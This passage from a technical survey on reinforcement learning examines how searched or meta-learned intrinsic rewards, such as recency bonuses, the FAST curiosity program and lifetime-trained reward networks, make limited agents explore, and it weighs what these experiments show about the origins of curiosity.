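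These rewards are unlike curiosity because they depend only on the agent's hunger and the current state of the boxes. Opening a box for the thousandth time earns as much as opening it for the first time. In 2009 the researchers wrote of "curiosity and manipulation of boxes", but the search could only find a reward for manipulation because none of the 54,000 functions took the agent's history as input.

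### Searching for a hidden worm

The 2010 foraging experiment gave the reward function that access. The world is a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the right-hand end of one of them. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until the agent finds it. A lifetime lasts 10,000 steps.

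This agent plans instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model at every step. It is a certainty-equivalent agent, meaning it plans as if its beliefs would never change. Its model is also inherently wrong because it includes only what the agent currently sees, while the worm's position depends on where the agent last ate.

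With the fitness-based reward, which is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, this mistake badly hurts the agent's search for food. Suppose the agent has entered the end of the top corridor once and eaten a worm there. Its model now predicts a worm there every time, but the new worm is in another corridor. After $k$ fruitless returns, the model's estimated chance of a worm is $1/(k+1)$, which never reaches zero. The agent has no record of food in the other corridors, and its model predicts that an untried action will change nothing. The top corridor therefore remains the best prospect under the model, and the agent keeps returning to it even though the worm cannot be there.

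The researchers looked for rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\Big)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The recency term is 0 for an action the agent took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. A count bonus shrinks for good as visits accumulate, but this term recovers whenever the agent leaves an action alone for a while. That suits a world in which a corridor that was empty before the last meal may now contain the worm.

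The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same task with the same weights for 200,000 steps and added a planner that tracks where the worm can still be.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.0000086 |
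| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks the worm | – | – | – | 0.1153 |

The fitness-based agent gets stuck after eating about one worm and averages fewer than two over 200,000 steps. Random movement does much better because it never settles on one corridor. The best reward yields nearly seven times as many worms as random movement because it sends the agent to whatever it has neglected longest, so the agent sweeps the grid systematically. The agent's model still wrongly predicts worms where there are none, but the recency term is large enough to override those predictions.

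This reward resembles curiosity in that the agent is rewarded for experiences it has not had lately, and its behaviour is exploratory too. The reward also comes close to making novelty valuable for its own sake. Repeating an action after two steps gives a reward of 0.989 × 0.5 ≈ 0.49, more than three times the 0.147 for a meal. The agent receives this even for walking into a wall it has hit many times before, provided it has not done so recently. The agent is therefore rewarded for variety whether or not it learns anything, and such useless actions presumably explain some of its shortfall against the planner that tracks the worm.

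### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute these gains to the agents' limits. If they are right, removing those limits should remove the gains, and agents with different limits should need different rewards.

Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the foraging agent see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, the agent has to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. With a shorter horizon, it sometimes sees no reward at the end of any plan and chooses at random, so a recency reward can give it some direction. They searched for the best reward for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because the agent acts randomly whatever its reward. At depths of 8 and above, the task reward was already enough. At depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much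 as at least two extra steps of planning.

The length of life is also a limit. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes a Q-learning agent that can eat worms for 0.04 each or use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. Fishing is harder to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The best reward changed with the length of the lifetime:

- Up to about 12,000 steps, the agent had no time to learn to fish. The best reward paid a little for eating worms and nothing for fish.
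- Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would not have had enough time left to benefit. The best reward paid a lot for worms and heavily penalised eating fish, although the task reward for a fish is 25 times that for a worm.
- From 26,000 steps, the best reward paid a lot for fish and penalised eating worms.

With the best version of the task reward, agents switched to fishing only once lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. The search selected a reward suited to the length of the agent's lifetime, so the agent did not need that length as an input.

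The same kind of search can also produce an aversion to the unpredictable. Sorg and colleagues built another world, in which the shortest way to the food leads through a dark room two cells long. The agent cannot tell the two cells apart, so its model wrongly predicts that it will sometimes enter at one end and come straight out at the other. With the task reward, the agent keeps going in and out on the same side. The researchers let the search use two features. One measures how wrong the model is in each place, and the other is high for actions the agent has rarely tried.

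The best reward weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. With these weights, the agent avoided the dark room and collected 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the task reward. An ideal agent that avoids the room would collect 0.0903. Rewarding prediction error, the usual way to make an agent curious, would have sent it towards the room. The small bonus for rarely tried actions was included because a new agent's model is wrong everywhere, and an agent that only avoided errors might never gather the experience to correct them.

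The error feature averages signed errors, so if the model gives an event a probability of 0.1 and the event happens a tenth of the time, the errors cancel. A television showing random noise would therefore score close to zero, and incur little penalty, once the model had learned the right probabilities. The dark room keeps a high score because this model cannot represent what happens there, however much data the agent collects.

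Similar weights worked in a second world, where a fan blew the agent away from the food and the model could not represent the wind. These weights, rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, gave 0.0801 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for the task reward. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary sign that one reward can help in several environments if the agent has the same weakness in each.

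### What potential-based shaping can and cannot repair

Potential-based shaping cannot replace these rewards, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the foraging agent needs a different one. That agent already finds the best policy for its model, which is to go back to the same corridor. A potential that depends on what the agent sees adds the same amount to the value of every plan from a given position, so the agent would make the same choices and still get stuck.

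In the boxes world, the effect of shaping may wear off too soon to help. Shaping effectively changes only the starting values in the Q-learning table, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues argue that in the step condition, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food appeared. They did not test a shaped agent, and the effect might last if the learning rate were low enough. Shaping could also speed up learning in the constant condition, where food is available from the start. The case against shaping is therefore weaker here than in the foraging world.

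Shaping works well for agents whose only problem is that they plan too few steps ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that shaping with a potential changes the ranking of plans in the same way as adding an estimate of future reward at the point where each plan stops. Chess programs use such estimates to score the position at the end of a line of moves. If the estimate is exactly right, it fully makes up for the missing steps, and no other reward can do better for an agent that has a correct model and calculates exactly within its horizon.

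Other limits cause errors along the way. Suppose two plans lead from state 1 to state 3, one through state 2 and the other through state 4. In both cases a potential $\Phi$ adds

$$-\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3),$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. A potential can never make the agent prefer one route to the other, but an unrestricted reward can, by paying more for passing through state 4. The recency reward does this when it favours a route the agent has not taken lately. Planners that estimate values from random samples also make errors at every step of a plan, and Sorg and colleagues found that unrestricted rewards corrected them better than potentials did.

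### How much emerged

Singh and colleagues call the rewards they found emergent, and they conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. But in the foraging experiment, they designed the recency feature themselves. They reasoned that an agent that cannot see the worm needs to explore systematically and persistently, and they looked for a reward that would make it do so. Their feature resembles one that Sutton used in 1990 for a similar purpose. Multiplying both of the reward's weights by the same positive number does not change the agent's behavior, so the search only had to find their signs and relative sizes.

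Sorg acknowledges that the features in his experiments came from intuition. In the dark room, all three weights had the signs the researchers expected, and only their sizes were hard to guess. The boxes search had more freedom because it had seven numbers to set. But the researchers included the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them, and they chose the values to try after some experience with the task.

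One reply is that the claim is about selection pressure and does not require the search to invent anything. Singh and colleagues leave open what process does the searching. They argue that when another reward leads to more fitness than the fitness-based one, there is pressure to reward behaviour that helps only indirectly. In the foraging world, agents with the recency reward eat about 409 worms in a lifetime, while agents with the fitness-based reward eat about one. If rewards varied in this respect and successful agents left more offspring, the recency reward would spread, whatever its origin. The search also did not have to favour novelty, since it could have given recency a zero or negative weight, as it did with model error in the dark room.

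This reply works for the claim about selection pressure, but that pressure depends on what else can vary. Calculating the recency term requires a memory of when the agent last took each action in each place. The agent's planner lacks such a memory, and in this experiment the memory can influence behaviour only through the reward. The planner that tracks the worm uses a memory directly. It collects 0.1153 worms per step without a reward for novelty, against 0.0745 for the agent with the recency reward. If evolution could improve the planner as easily as the reward, it might favour the better planner, unless the burden of the extra computation outweighed the benefit of the additional food.

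The foraging result therefore supports the claim that selection favours a reward for novelty when one is available and the learner is fixed and has this particular weakness. Testing whether a search could also invent such a reward would require the search to build reward functions from simpler parts that don't include a recency feature.

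## Searching for curiosity as a computer program

Genetic programming builds programs out of small operations, keeps those that score well and makes new ones by altering and recombining them. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on the grid where an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues had already compared thousands of reward functions there by brute force. Each of Niekum's reward functions was a small program that took the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs. The agent ate more with the best of these than with the best brute-force function, because the search could fine-tune the numbers in a program instead of picking them from a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input helped slightly more. Niekum then added up to four random inputs, and the search slowed down only a little, so it apparently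 came to leave them out of its programs.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) added an evolved function to the task reward. They tested it on a fixed task, on changing tasks and with short agent lifetimes. The improvement was slight on the fixed task and larger in the other two cases, where the agent has less time to benefit from what it learns.

Like the rewards in the boxes experiment, these functions could not reward novelty, because none of their inputs recorded where the agent had been. A reward for standing in corners, where the food and water are, could still lead a new agent to search the right places.

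### Building a curiosity module

In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over programs that could store past experience. They hypothesized that curiosity evolved because it makes animals explore early in life, which gives them experience that helps them obtain more reward over their whole lives.

The inner loop is always PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The search varies a curiosity module, a program that receives every observation, action and task reward and outputs the only reward that PPO gets. This is a version of the optimal reward problem, with the module as the reward function.

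The module has two parts. An intrinsic program calculates an intrinsic reward $i_t$ from the agent's action and its observations before and after that action. A combiner merges $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$. The researchers searched for the two parts separately.

An intrinsic program is a network of operations that feed into one another. Some operations do arithmetic, measure distances, or keep lists of recent values. Others are neural networks, which either have fixed random weights or train during the agent's lifetime. Training serves as a memory even without a visit counter, because a network's prediction errors carry information about where the agent has been.

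This partly answers the objection to the foraging experiment, where the researchers had supplied the recency feature themselves. But the parts were not neutral, since the team studied existing curiosity algorithms before choosing nearly three dozen operations, according to MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new "curiosity" algorithms*. The language can express random network distillation, but not visit counts or rewards for learning progress. It is also unclear where the ideas come from in newer methods such as *LaRes*, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions and improves them according to how well the resulting policies perform. If such a model proposed a novelty bonus, the idea might have come from papers in its training data.

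The language also lets one program run on very different tasks. An operation that takes an observation becomes an image-processing network if the agent sees pictures, and an ordinary network if it receives a list of joint angles. The program can therefore work with a new body or a new kind of input, though its networks start untrained each time.

### Narrowing down 52,000 programs

Alet and colleagues limited each intrinsic program to seven operations. To find duplicates, they fed pairs of programs the same made-up data for tens of steps and compared the outputs. They also threw out programs whose networks could meet their training goal without using the data. For example, a network trained to make its own output small can learn to output zero. About 52,000 programs remained.

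The test was a grid world in which an agent turned and moved around a room that it saw as an image. A lifetime lasted 2,500 steps. There was no task reward, and the score was the number of different cells the agent visited.

Even here, testing everything would have been slow, so the researchers used two shortcuts:

- They predicted each program's score from how often it used each operation, based on the ten most similar programs they had already tested. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real scores. Still, the researchers estimated that testing the most promising programs first, with a random pick one time in ten, would find 88% of the best 1% after half the programs. A random order would find 50%. They therefore stopped at about 26,000.
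- They cut a program's run short if its learning curve fell clearly below those of the 625 best programs on the same machine.

The search ran on 32 GPUs for ten hours. Most programs scored about the same, and only around 0.5% did significantly better. Of the best 16, 13 were versions of one algorithm and 3 were versions of another. The researchers did not know of any earlier work that proposed either algorithm.

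### How FAST computes its reward

The best program, Fast Action-Space Transition or FAST, needs only five operations. It has one neural network, which takes an observation and outputs a score for each possible action. At every step:

1. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and its observation changes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.
2. The network produces one set of action scores from $s_t$ and another from $s_{t+1}$.
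3. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the two sets.
4. The network adjusts its weights so that its scores for $s_{t+1}$ better predict $a_t$, the action the agent has just taken.

As a formula, the reward is

$$i_t = \lVert \mathrm{NN}(s_{t+1}) - \mathrm{NN}(s_t) \rVert.$$

Suppose the actions are turning left, turning right and moving forward. If the scores are (2, 0, 0) before a step and (0, 0, 2) after it, the reward is $\sqrt{4+0+4} \approx 2.83$. If the agent walks into a wall and its view stays the same, so do the scores, and the reward is zero, unlike the recency reward in the foraging experiment.

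To explain why this makes an agent explore, Schneider, Alet and colleagues suggest in *Effective, interpretable algorithms for curiosity automatically discovered by evolutionary search* that the reward has two sources. In an unfamiliar place, the network's scores are erratic because it has had no practice there, so arriving produces a large difference. In a familiar place, the network has learned the agent's habits, and the agent earns reward by moving between places where it tends to act differently.

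Only the reward for unfamiliar places resembles curiosity. Under the formula, an agent could also earn reward indefinitely by turning left and right on the spot. The network would learn which view follows each turn, so its scores would differ at every step. FAST therefore doesn't guarantee exploration. In the search, PPO agents with this reward visited many cells in 2,500 steps, but a different learner or a much longer life might lead to turning on the spot instead.

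The other algorithm, cycle-consistency intrinsic motivation, uses a fixed random network to turn each observation into a list of numbers, as random network distillation does. A second network learns to produce something like the list for the next observation, and a third learns to recover the current list from the second network's output. The program applies all three networks in sequence to both $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and the reward is the distance between the two results. The reward is high when the predictions are still poor or when the agent moves to a state that looks very different. Alet and colleagues conjecture that people had missed FAST because it looked too simple to work, and this algorithm because it was too hard to design.

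### A combiner that depends on age

An agent that receives only intrinsic reward does very badly at acrobot, where it must swing up a jointed arm, and at lunar lander, where it must land a simulated spacecraft. According to Schneider and colleagues, the agent learns to avoid the goal because reaching it would end the intrinsic reward, as with the car in the valley.

The team searched for a combiner in lunar lander, using an intrinsic program from an earlier search that resembled random network distillation. There were 2,500 candidates with up to five operations each. They could use the intrinsic reward, the task reward and the agent's age $\tau = t/T$, the fraction of its lifetime that has passed. The best was

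$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1+i_t-\tau)\,i_t+\tau\,r_t}{1+i_t}.$$

This is a weighted average, in which the intrinsic reward has weight $1+i_t-\tau$ and the task reward has weight $\tau$. At birth $\tau = 0$, so the task reward drops out and $\hat r_t = i_t$. At the end of life $\tau = 1$ and

$$\hat r_t = \frac{i_t^2 + r_t}{1+i_t},$$

which is close to $r_t$ if $i_t$ is small. With an intrinsic reward of 0.1, the agent receives:

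| Age $\tau$ | Reward on a step with task reward 0 | Reward on a step with task reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.509 |
| 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.918 |

The agent's reward changes completely from curiosity to task reward only if the intrinsic reward $i_t$ has become small by the end of the agent's life. If $i_t$ were still 2 at that point, the agent would receive 1.33 for a step without task reward and 1.67 for a step with a task reward of 1.

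The declining weight on curiosity fits the earlier calculation about when to try an unknown option, in which the ideal bonus fell to zero by the last episode. But this combiner also withholds task reward early in the agent's lifetime, which that calculation gave no reason to do. An agent that lands perfectly on its first step gets no task reward for it.

The designers supplied the agent's age as an input and a weighted average as a ready-made operation, but the search could still have ignored age or made curiosity grow with it. The combiner is better evidence about timing than FAST is about the origin of curiosity, because the team tuned the combiner on task reward. However, the evidence comes from one game and one intrinsic program, and the researchers left the search for other combiners to future work.

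### Transfer to other tasks

Alet and colleagues ran the 2,000 best programs from the grid with this combiner in lunar lander and acrobot. Lifetimes lasted 37,500 steps in lunar lander and 50,000 in acrobot, and the agents received lists of numbers instead of images. More than 90% of the programs that had scored significantly well in the grid also did well in each new task. They report that the discovered programs did better than published algorithms in acrobot and about as well in lunar lander.

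They then tested the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper, for 500,000 steps each. They compared these programs with random network distillation, two other published algorithms that the language can express, and baselines whose intrinsic reward was 0, 1, −1 or random noise. They ran two trials of each algorithm and pooled the results within each group. The table gives intervals of one standard deviation around the mean reward per episode.

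| Group | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Discovered programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The discovered programs performed about as well as published algorithms designed by people, though the published algorithms have higher midpoints on both robots. The discovered programs clearly beat the baselines on the ant. Their advantage on the hopper is less certain than the researchers' word "significantly" suggests, because the midpoints are about 198 apart, which is roughly 1.8 standard deviations of the difference if the errors are independent.

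No baseline agent received the full task reward. All trials used the combiner, which reduces to $\hat r_t = \tau r_t$ when $i_t = 0$, so an agent with no intrinsic reward receives almost nothing for early successes. The comparison therefore shows that these intrinsic rewards are better than uninformative ones under this combiner, but not how much they would add to plain task reward.

Transfer from one small grid to walking robots is still impressive, and it suggests that FAST rewards something more general than the layout of a room. But such transfer has limits. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a reward found by search gave no protection against an action that was absent during the search.

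### Exploration was the target

The main weakness of this work as a test of the evolutionary hypothesis is how it scored programs in the grid. Alet and colleagues chose programs by the number of distinct cells that agents visited, which let them test intrinsic rewards quickly without a combiner but made exploration the goal of the search. FAST's success shows that a certain mechanism makes PPO agents explore and works in other tasks, but it cannot show that selection for task reward alone would produce curiosity.

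The lunar lander and acrobot results come closer, because the researchers measured task reward in those environments and found that better explorers tended to collect more of it. But all 2,000 programs had already passed the test in the grid, so a program that explored little and still earned a lot of task reward would probably have been eliminated before anyone measured that reward.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by selecting on task reward from the start. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grids. They always received the full task reward, plus three hand-written bonuses: for causing a change in their own state, for visiting rarely visited states, and for being close to the goal. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the weight each bonus should have at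 five points during training. They scored each set of weights by the trained agent's task reward, so exploring during training did not directly lower the score.

In every run, the best schedule began with novelty as the largest of the three bonuses. This supports the case for curiosity early in life, although the designer had again supplied the novelty bonus. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports that in the harder task, the search improved its schedules over several generations. In the easier task, it found nothing better than the best of its first 12 candidates, and the four algorithms produced only two distinct patterns.

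It is less clear what should follow the early novelty. On both tasks, the schedule with the highest average return shifted from novelty towards closeness to the goal. It beat task reward alone by 0.902 to 0.871 on the easier task and by 0.744 to 0.668 on the harder one. Both leads are small compared with the variation between training runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance. Three of the four schedules for the harder task ended with novelty dominant, and all three averaged at least slightly more than task reward alone. On the easier task, none of the other three schedules beat task reward alone, and the two that kept novelty dominant failed completely in seven of ten training runs.

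## A reward function learned over many lifetimes

The searches described so far don't show whether task reward alone can produce a reward for novelty. People designed the recency feature in the foraging experiment, and Alet and colleagues scored their programs by how many cells an agent visited. Zheng and colleagues' reward function is an ordinary neural network with a memory and no built-in measure of novelty, and they trained it only to raise the task reward that agents collect over a lifetime. In a world with a hidden goal, the trained network rewarded agents for visiting new places only until they found the goal.

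### A gradient that passes through the learner

A brute-force search can compare a few thousand reward functions, but when the reward function is a network with thousands of adjustable weights, there are far too many settings to try. The alternative is to calculate, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise the agent's task reward. This is difficult because the reward function affects task reward only indirectly, by changing how the policy learns and therefore how much task reward it collects.

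Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, handled the two steps with the chain rule from calculus:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the weights of the reward function, $\theta'$ for the policy's weights after an update, and $J^{ex}$ for the expected task reward. The first factor measures how a small change in the updated policy affects task reward, and the second measures how a small change in the reward function affects the updated policy. Their product is a meta-gradient, a gradient of the outer objective that passes through the inner loop's learning.

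Suppose a policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and left gives a task reward of 1 while right gives 0. The agent goes left. With a learning rate of 0.1, an intrinsic reward of 1 for that move raises the probability of left from 0.5 to about 0.5125, so the expected task reward of the next choice rises by 0.0125. The meta-gradient is therefore positive, and the outer loop increases the intrinsic reward for going left. If left had given −1, the same update would have lowered the expected task reward by 0.0125, and the outer loop would have reduced the intrinsic reward.

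The earlier gradient method of Sorg and colleagues worked only for agents that plan with a model. The 2018 method worked for agents that learn, and adding its learned reward to the game score improved results on most of the 15 Atari games tested. But the researchers trained that reward over a single lifetime in a single game, and it depended only on the current observation and action. It had no record of where the agent had been, so it could not reward a first visit differently from a hundredth.

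### One reward network and many new learners

The 2020 version adds the two missing ingredients, a memory and many lifetimes. It works as follows:

1. The outer loop draws a task and creates a policy with random weights. It runs 64 such lifetimes in parallel.
2. At every step, the reward network receives the latest state, action and task reward, and a marker if an episode has ended. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a running summary of the lifetime. From this it calculates an intrinsic reward between about −1.57 and 1.57.
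3. Every few steps, the policy updates its weights to get more intrinsic reward. It never trains on the task reward directly, and it has no memory apart from its weights.
4. After five policy updates, the outer loop uses the meta-gradient to adjust the reward network.
5. When the lifetime ends, a new random policy takes over in a new task. The reward network keeps its weights but starts with an empty memory.

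The outer loop maximises the lifetime return $G^{\text{life}}$, averaged over tasks $T$ and initial policies $\theta_0$:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,T}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the history of one lifetime. This is the optimal reward problem again, with the reward functions that the network can express as the set to search. The inner loop is a standard policy-gradient method, which makes an action more probable if a high reward followed it:

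$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\hat G_t$ is the discounted sum of intrinsic rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The policy therefore doesn't take later episodes into account, and it learns to explore for their benefit only if the intrinsic reward encourages it. The designers also added a small fixed bonus for randomness in the policy, so they built in some undirected exploration themselves.

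The meta-gradient has the form

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta \theta_t\,\big]$$

This resembles the policy update, except that $G_t$ is the task reward over the remaining lifetime and the last factor measures how the reward network shaped the policy that took the action. If an action led to a high task return later in the agent's life, the outer loop changes the reward network so that future policies will be more likely to take that action in the same circumstances.

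### The part of life that the gradient cannot reach

Calculating $\nabla_\eta \theta_t$ exactly would mean keeping every policy update since the start of the lifetime in memory. Zheng and colleagues therefore computed the gradient through only five updates at a time. In the world with the hidden goal, five updates span 40 steps, while a lifetime can last 20,000. An agent that searches for 40 steps without finding the goal earns no reward within that window, even if it has ruled out a whole room.

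A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, makes up for this. It takes the history so far and predicts how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime. The outer loop adds this prediction at the point where the window ends:

$$G_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

The value function trains on the same estimates, so information about late rewards gradually passes back to earlier parts of the agent's life. Because its input is the agent's history, it can learn that an agent that has searched three rooms is likely to earn more future reward than one that has searched none, and the 40 steps that looked useless then receive credit.

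This corrects only part of the truncation. The value function accounts for the distant consequences of actions taken within the window, but the gradient ignores how a change in the policy's weights may influence actions long after the window closes. The experiments also used an outer discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a task reward 100 steps ahead counted for 37% of its value and one 300 steps ahead for 5%. The outer loop's objective therefore gave little weight to rewards late in a long lifetime.

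In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) found how much a short window can matter. They used the method of *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), in which the outer loop learns the whole rule for updating a policy instead of a reward, and gave the rule the agent's age and the length of its lifetime. When they trained the rule with truncated meta-gradients, it did not adjust consistently to the length of life. They then used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the rule and score each version by the agent's performance after its complete training. The resulting agents kept their policies random for longer when they had longer to live, and they did better at every length. The truncated training they describe had no lifetime value function, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not test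 this solution.

A related mistake is to use the wrong value estimate in the outer loop. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, used an outer loop to tune an agent's discount factor in a toy task where the reward for the best choice comes late. Standard methods used the inner loop's value estimate in the outer loop too, which undervalued late rewards because the inner loop discounted them more heavily. The meta-gradient then lowered the discount factor when it should have raised it, and the agent settled on the short-sighted choice. Using a separate value estimate for the outer loop fixed this. Zheng and colleagues had even more reason to use separate estimates, since their inner loop used a discount factor of 0.9 and its value estimates predicted intrinsic reward.

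### The hidden goal

The first world, Empty Rooms, is a four-room version of the building with the hidden tile. The goal is equally likely to be in any cell, and a lifetime lasts 200 episodes. Each episode starts in the centre of the top-left room and ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

Agents with the learned reward did better than agents with the task reward or a count-based bonus. Zheng and colleagues mapped the rewards agents received in their first 3,000 steps. If an agent had not yet found the goal, the learned reward favoured places it had not visited. If it had found the goal early in its lifetime, the reward led it straight back there and no longer favoured new places.

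The count bonus and a reward for prediction error produced the first kind of behaviour but interfered with the second, because neither formula accounts for the number of goals. The learned reward was trained over thousands of earlier lifetimes, each with exactly one goal.

*BAMDP Shaping* explains that searching an empty part of a maze is valuable, even though it yields no reward, because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search. In Empty Rooms, that value falls to nearly zero when the agent reaches the goal, since exploring the rest of the map can at most reveal a shorter route. The learned reward also drops at that point. The network was given neither visit counts nor a flag for "goal found", so it had to learn to extract both from the sequence of states and rewards.

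The comparison with the count bonus is somewhat uneven, because the learned reward took 200,000 outer updates, or roughly half a billion steps of practice in Empty Rooms, while a count bonus needs no practice. The learning curves, averaged over 30 runs, show that this practice helped later agents. The evidence that the network learned to reward novelty, and to stop doing so, comes from maps of individual lifetimes.

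### Three objects of uncertain value

Empty Rooms does not require the agent to accept a bad episode, because searching without success costs it nothing except time. The second world, Random ABC, does. It is a 5 × 5 room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after 10 steps. At the start of each lifetime, the world draws the objects' rewards from fixed ranges, and they stay the same for all 50 episodes:

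| Object | Range of possible rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that knows these ranges but never explores should always choose C, for an expected lifetime return of 12.5. If it instead visits A in the first episode, C in the second and the better of the two in the remaining 48, its expected return is $0 + 0.25 + 48 \times 0.396 \approx 19.25$, where 0.396 is the average value of the better of A and C. The agent should never visit B, because B cannot be worth more than C.

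Zheng and colleagues programmed this sequence by hand as a benchmark and treated it as an upper limit, but a slightly better plan exists. The visit to C is pointless when A turns out to be worth more than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of lifetimes, and skipping it then would add 0.125 to the average return. Agents with the learned reward came close to the benchmark.

The researchers examined the learned reward in a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1:

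| Episode | Objects already visited | Object that the learned reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A | C |
| 2, if the agent had gone to C first | C | A |
| 3 | A and C | A |

The preference for A in the first episode is the clearest case of exploration. C has the higher average reward, so going to A gives up 0.25 in expected immediate reward, which the agent can recover only through better choices later. The preference for A after a first visit to C is also exploration, since the agent already knows it can get 0.1 at C, and A is worth zero on average. Going to C after seeing 0.2 at A is weaker evidence, because a greedy agent that knew the ranges would do the same. In the third episode, the agent has nothing useful left to learn, and A is the better choice because 0.2 is more than 0.1.

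The network learned which uncertainties were worth resolving. Its learned reward for B was negative throughout, even though B's actual reward is exactly as uncertain as C's (both ranges are 0.5 wide). A bonus for uncertainty alone would treat the two objects alike, and a count bonus would send every new agent to B at least once.

The policy in this experiment could not have carried out the plan by itself, because it receives only the current state and its horizon ends with the episode. Its weights have to change enough between episodes to send it to A, then to C, and then perhaps back to A. The policy is updated every four steps and episodes last at most ten, so the reward network has only a few chances per episode to redirect it. The learned reward therefore has to indicate which outcomes are good and also be strong enough, at the right moments, to reverse the behavior it has just reinforced.

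### A key that is worth nothing

In the third world, Key-Box, the agent must pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes. The boxes' rewards come from the same ranges as before, and the key gives a reward of 0. The positions of the agent, the key and the boxes change every episode. This creates more than 3 billion possible states, so neither the policy nor the reward function can treat each state separately. A lifetime lasts 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps.

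Agents trained on the task reward did not learn to open any box. They got no reward for taking the key, and opening a random box with it was worth zero on average across all lifetimes and less than zero on average in half of them, which probably made it harder to learn from opening one. Agents trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

The key appears in every lifetime and always has the same use, so earlier lifetimes have already revealed everything a new agent could find out about it. An intrinsic reward for picking it up is a subgoal reward, which *BAMDP Shaping* groups with rewards for being close to a goal rather than with exploration bonuses. The same network therefore learned at least two kinds of intrinsic reward, and only the one for trying boxes of unknown value resembles curiosity.

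### Removing the history or the lifetime return

Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method. In one version, the reward network received only the current step as input. This version did much worse in every world, as expected, because a reward based only on the current step cannot depend on which rooms are still unexplored or what A was worth.

In another version, the network kept the history but the outer loop maximised the return of each episode instead of the lifetime. This hurt performance in Random ABC, in Key-Box, and in a version of the ABC world whose rewards change during a lifetime. The reason is clear in Random ABC, where a new agent's first episode earns an average task reward of 0 if it goes to A and 0.25 if it goes to C. An outer loop that scores episodes separately therefore lowers the intrinsic reward for first visits to A. In a lifetime where A is worth −0.6, the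 visit counts as a loss of 0.6, with no credit for what the agent learns from it.

The lifetime return also counts the other 49 episodes. Averaged over lifetimes, knowing A's value in those episodes adds more to the return than finding it out takes away, so the outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for a first visit to A.

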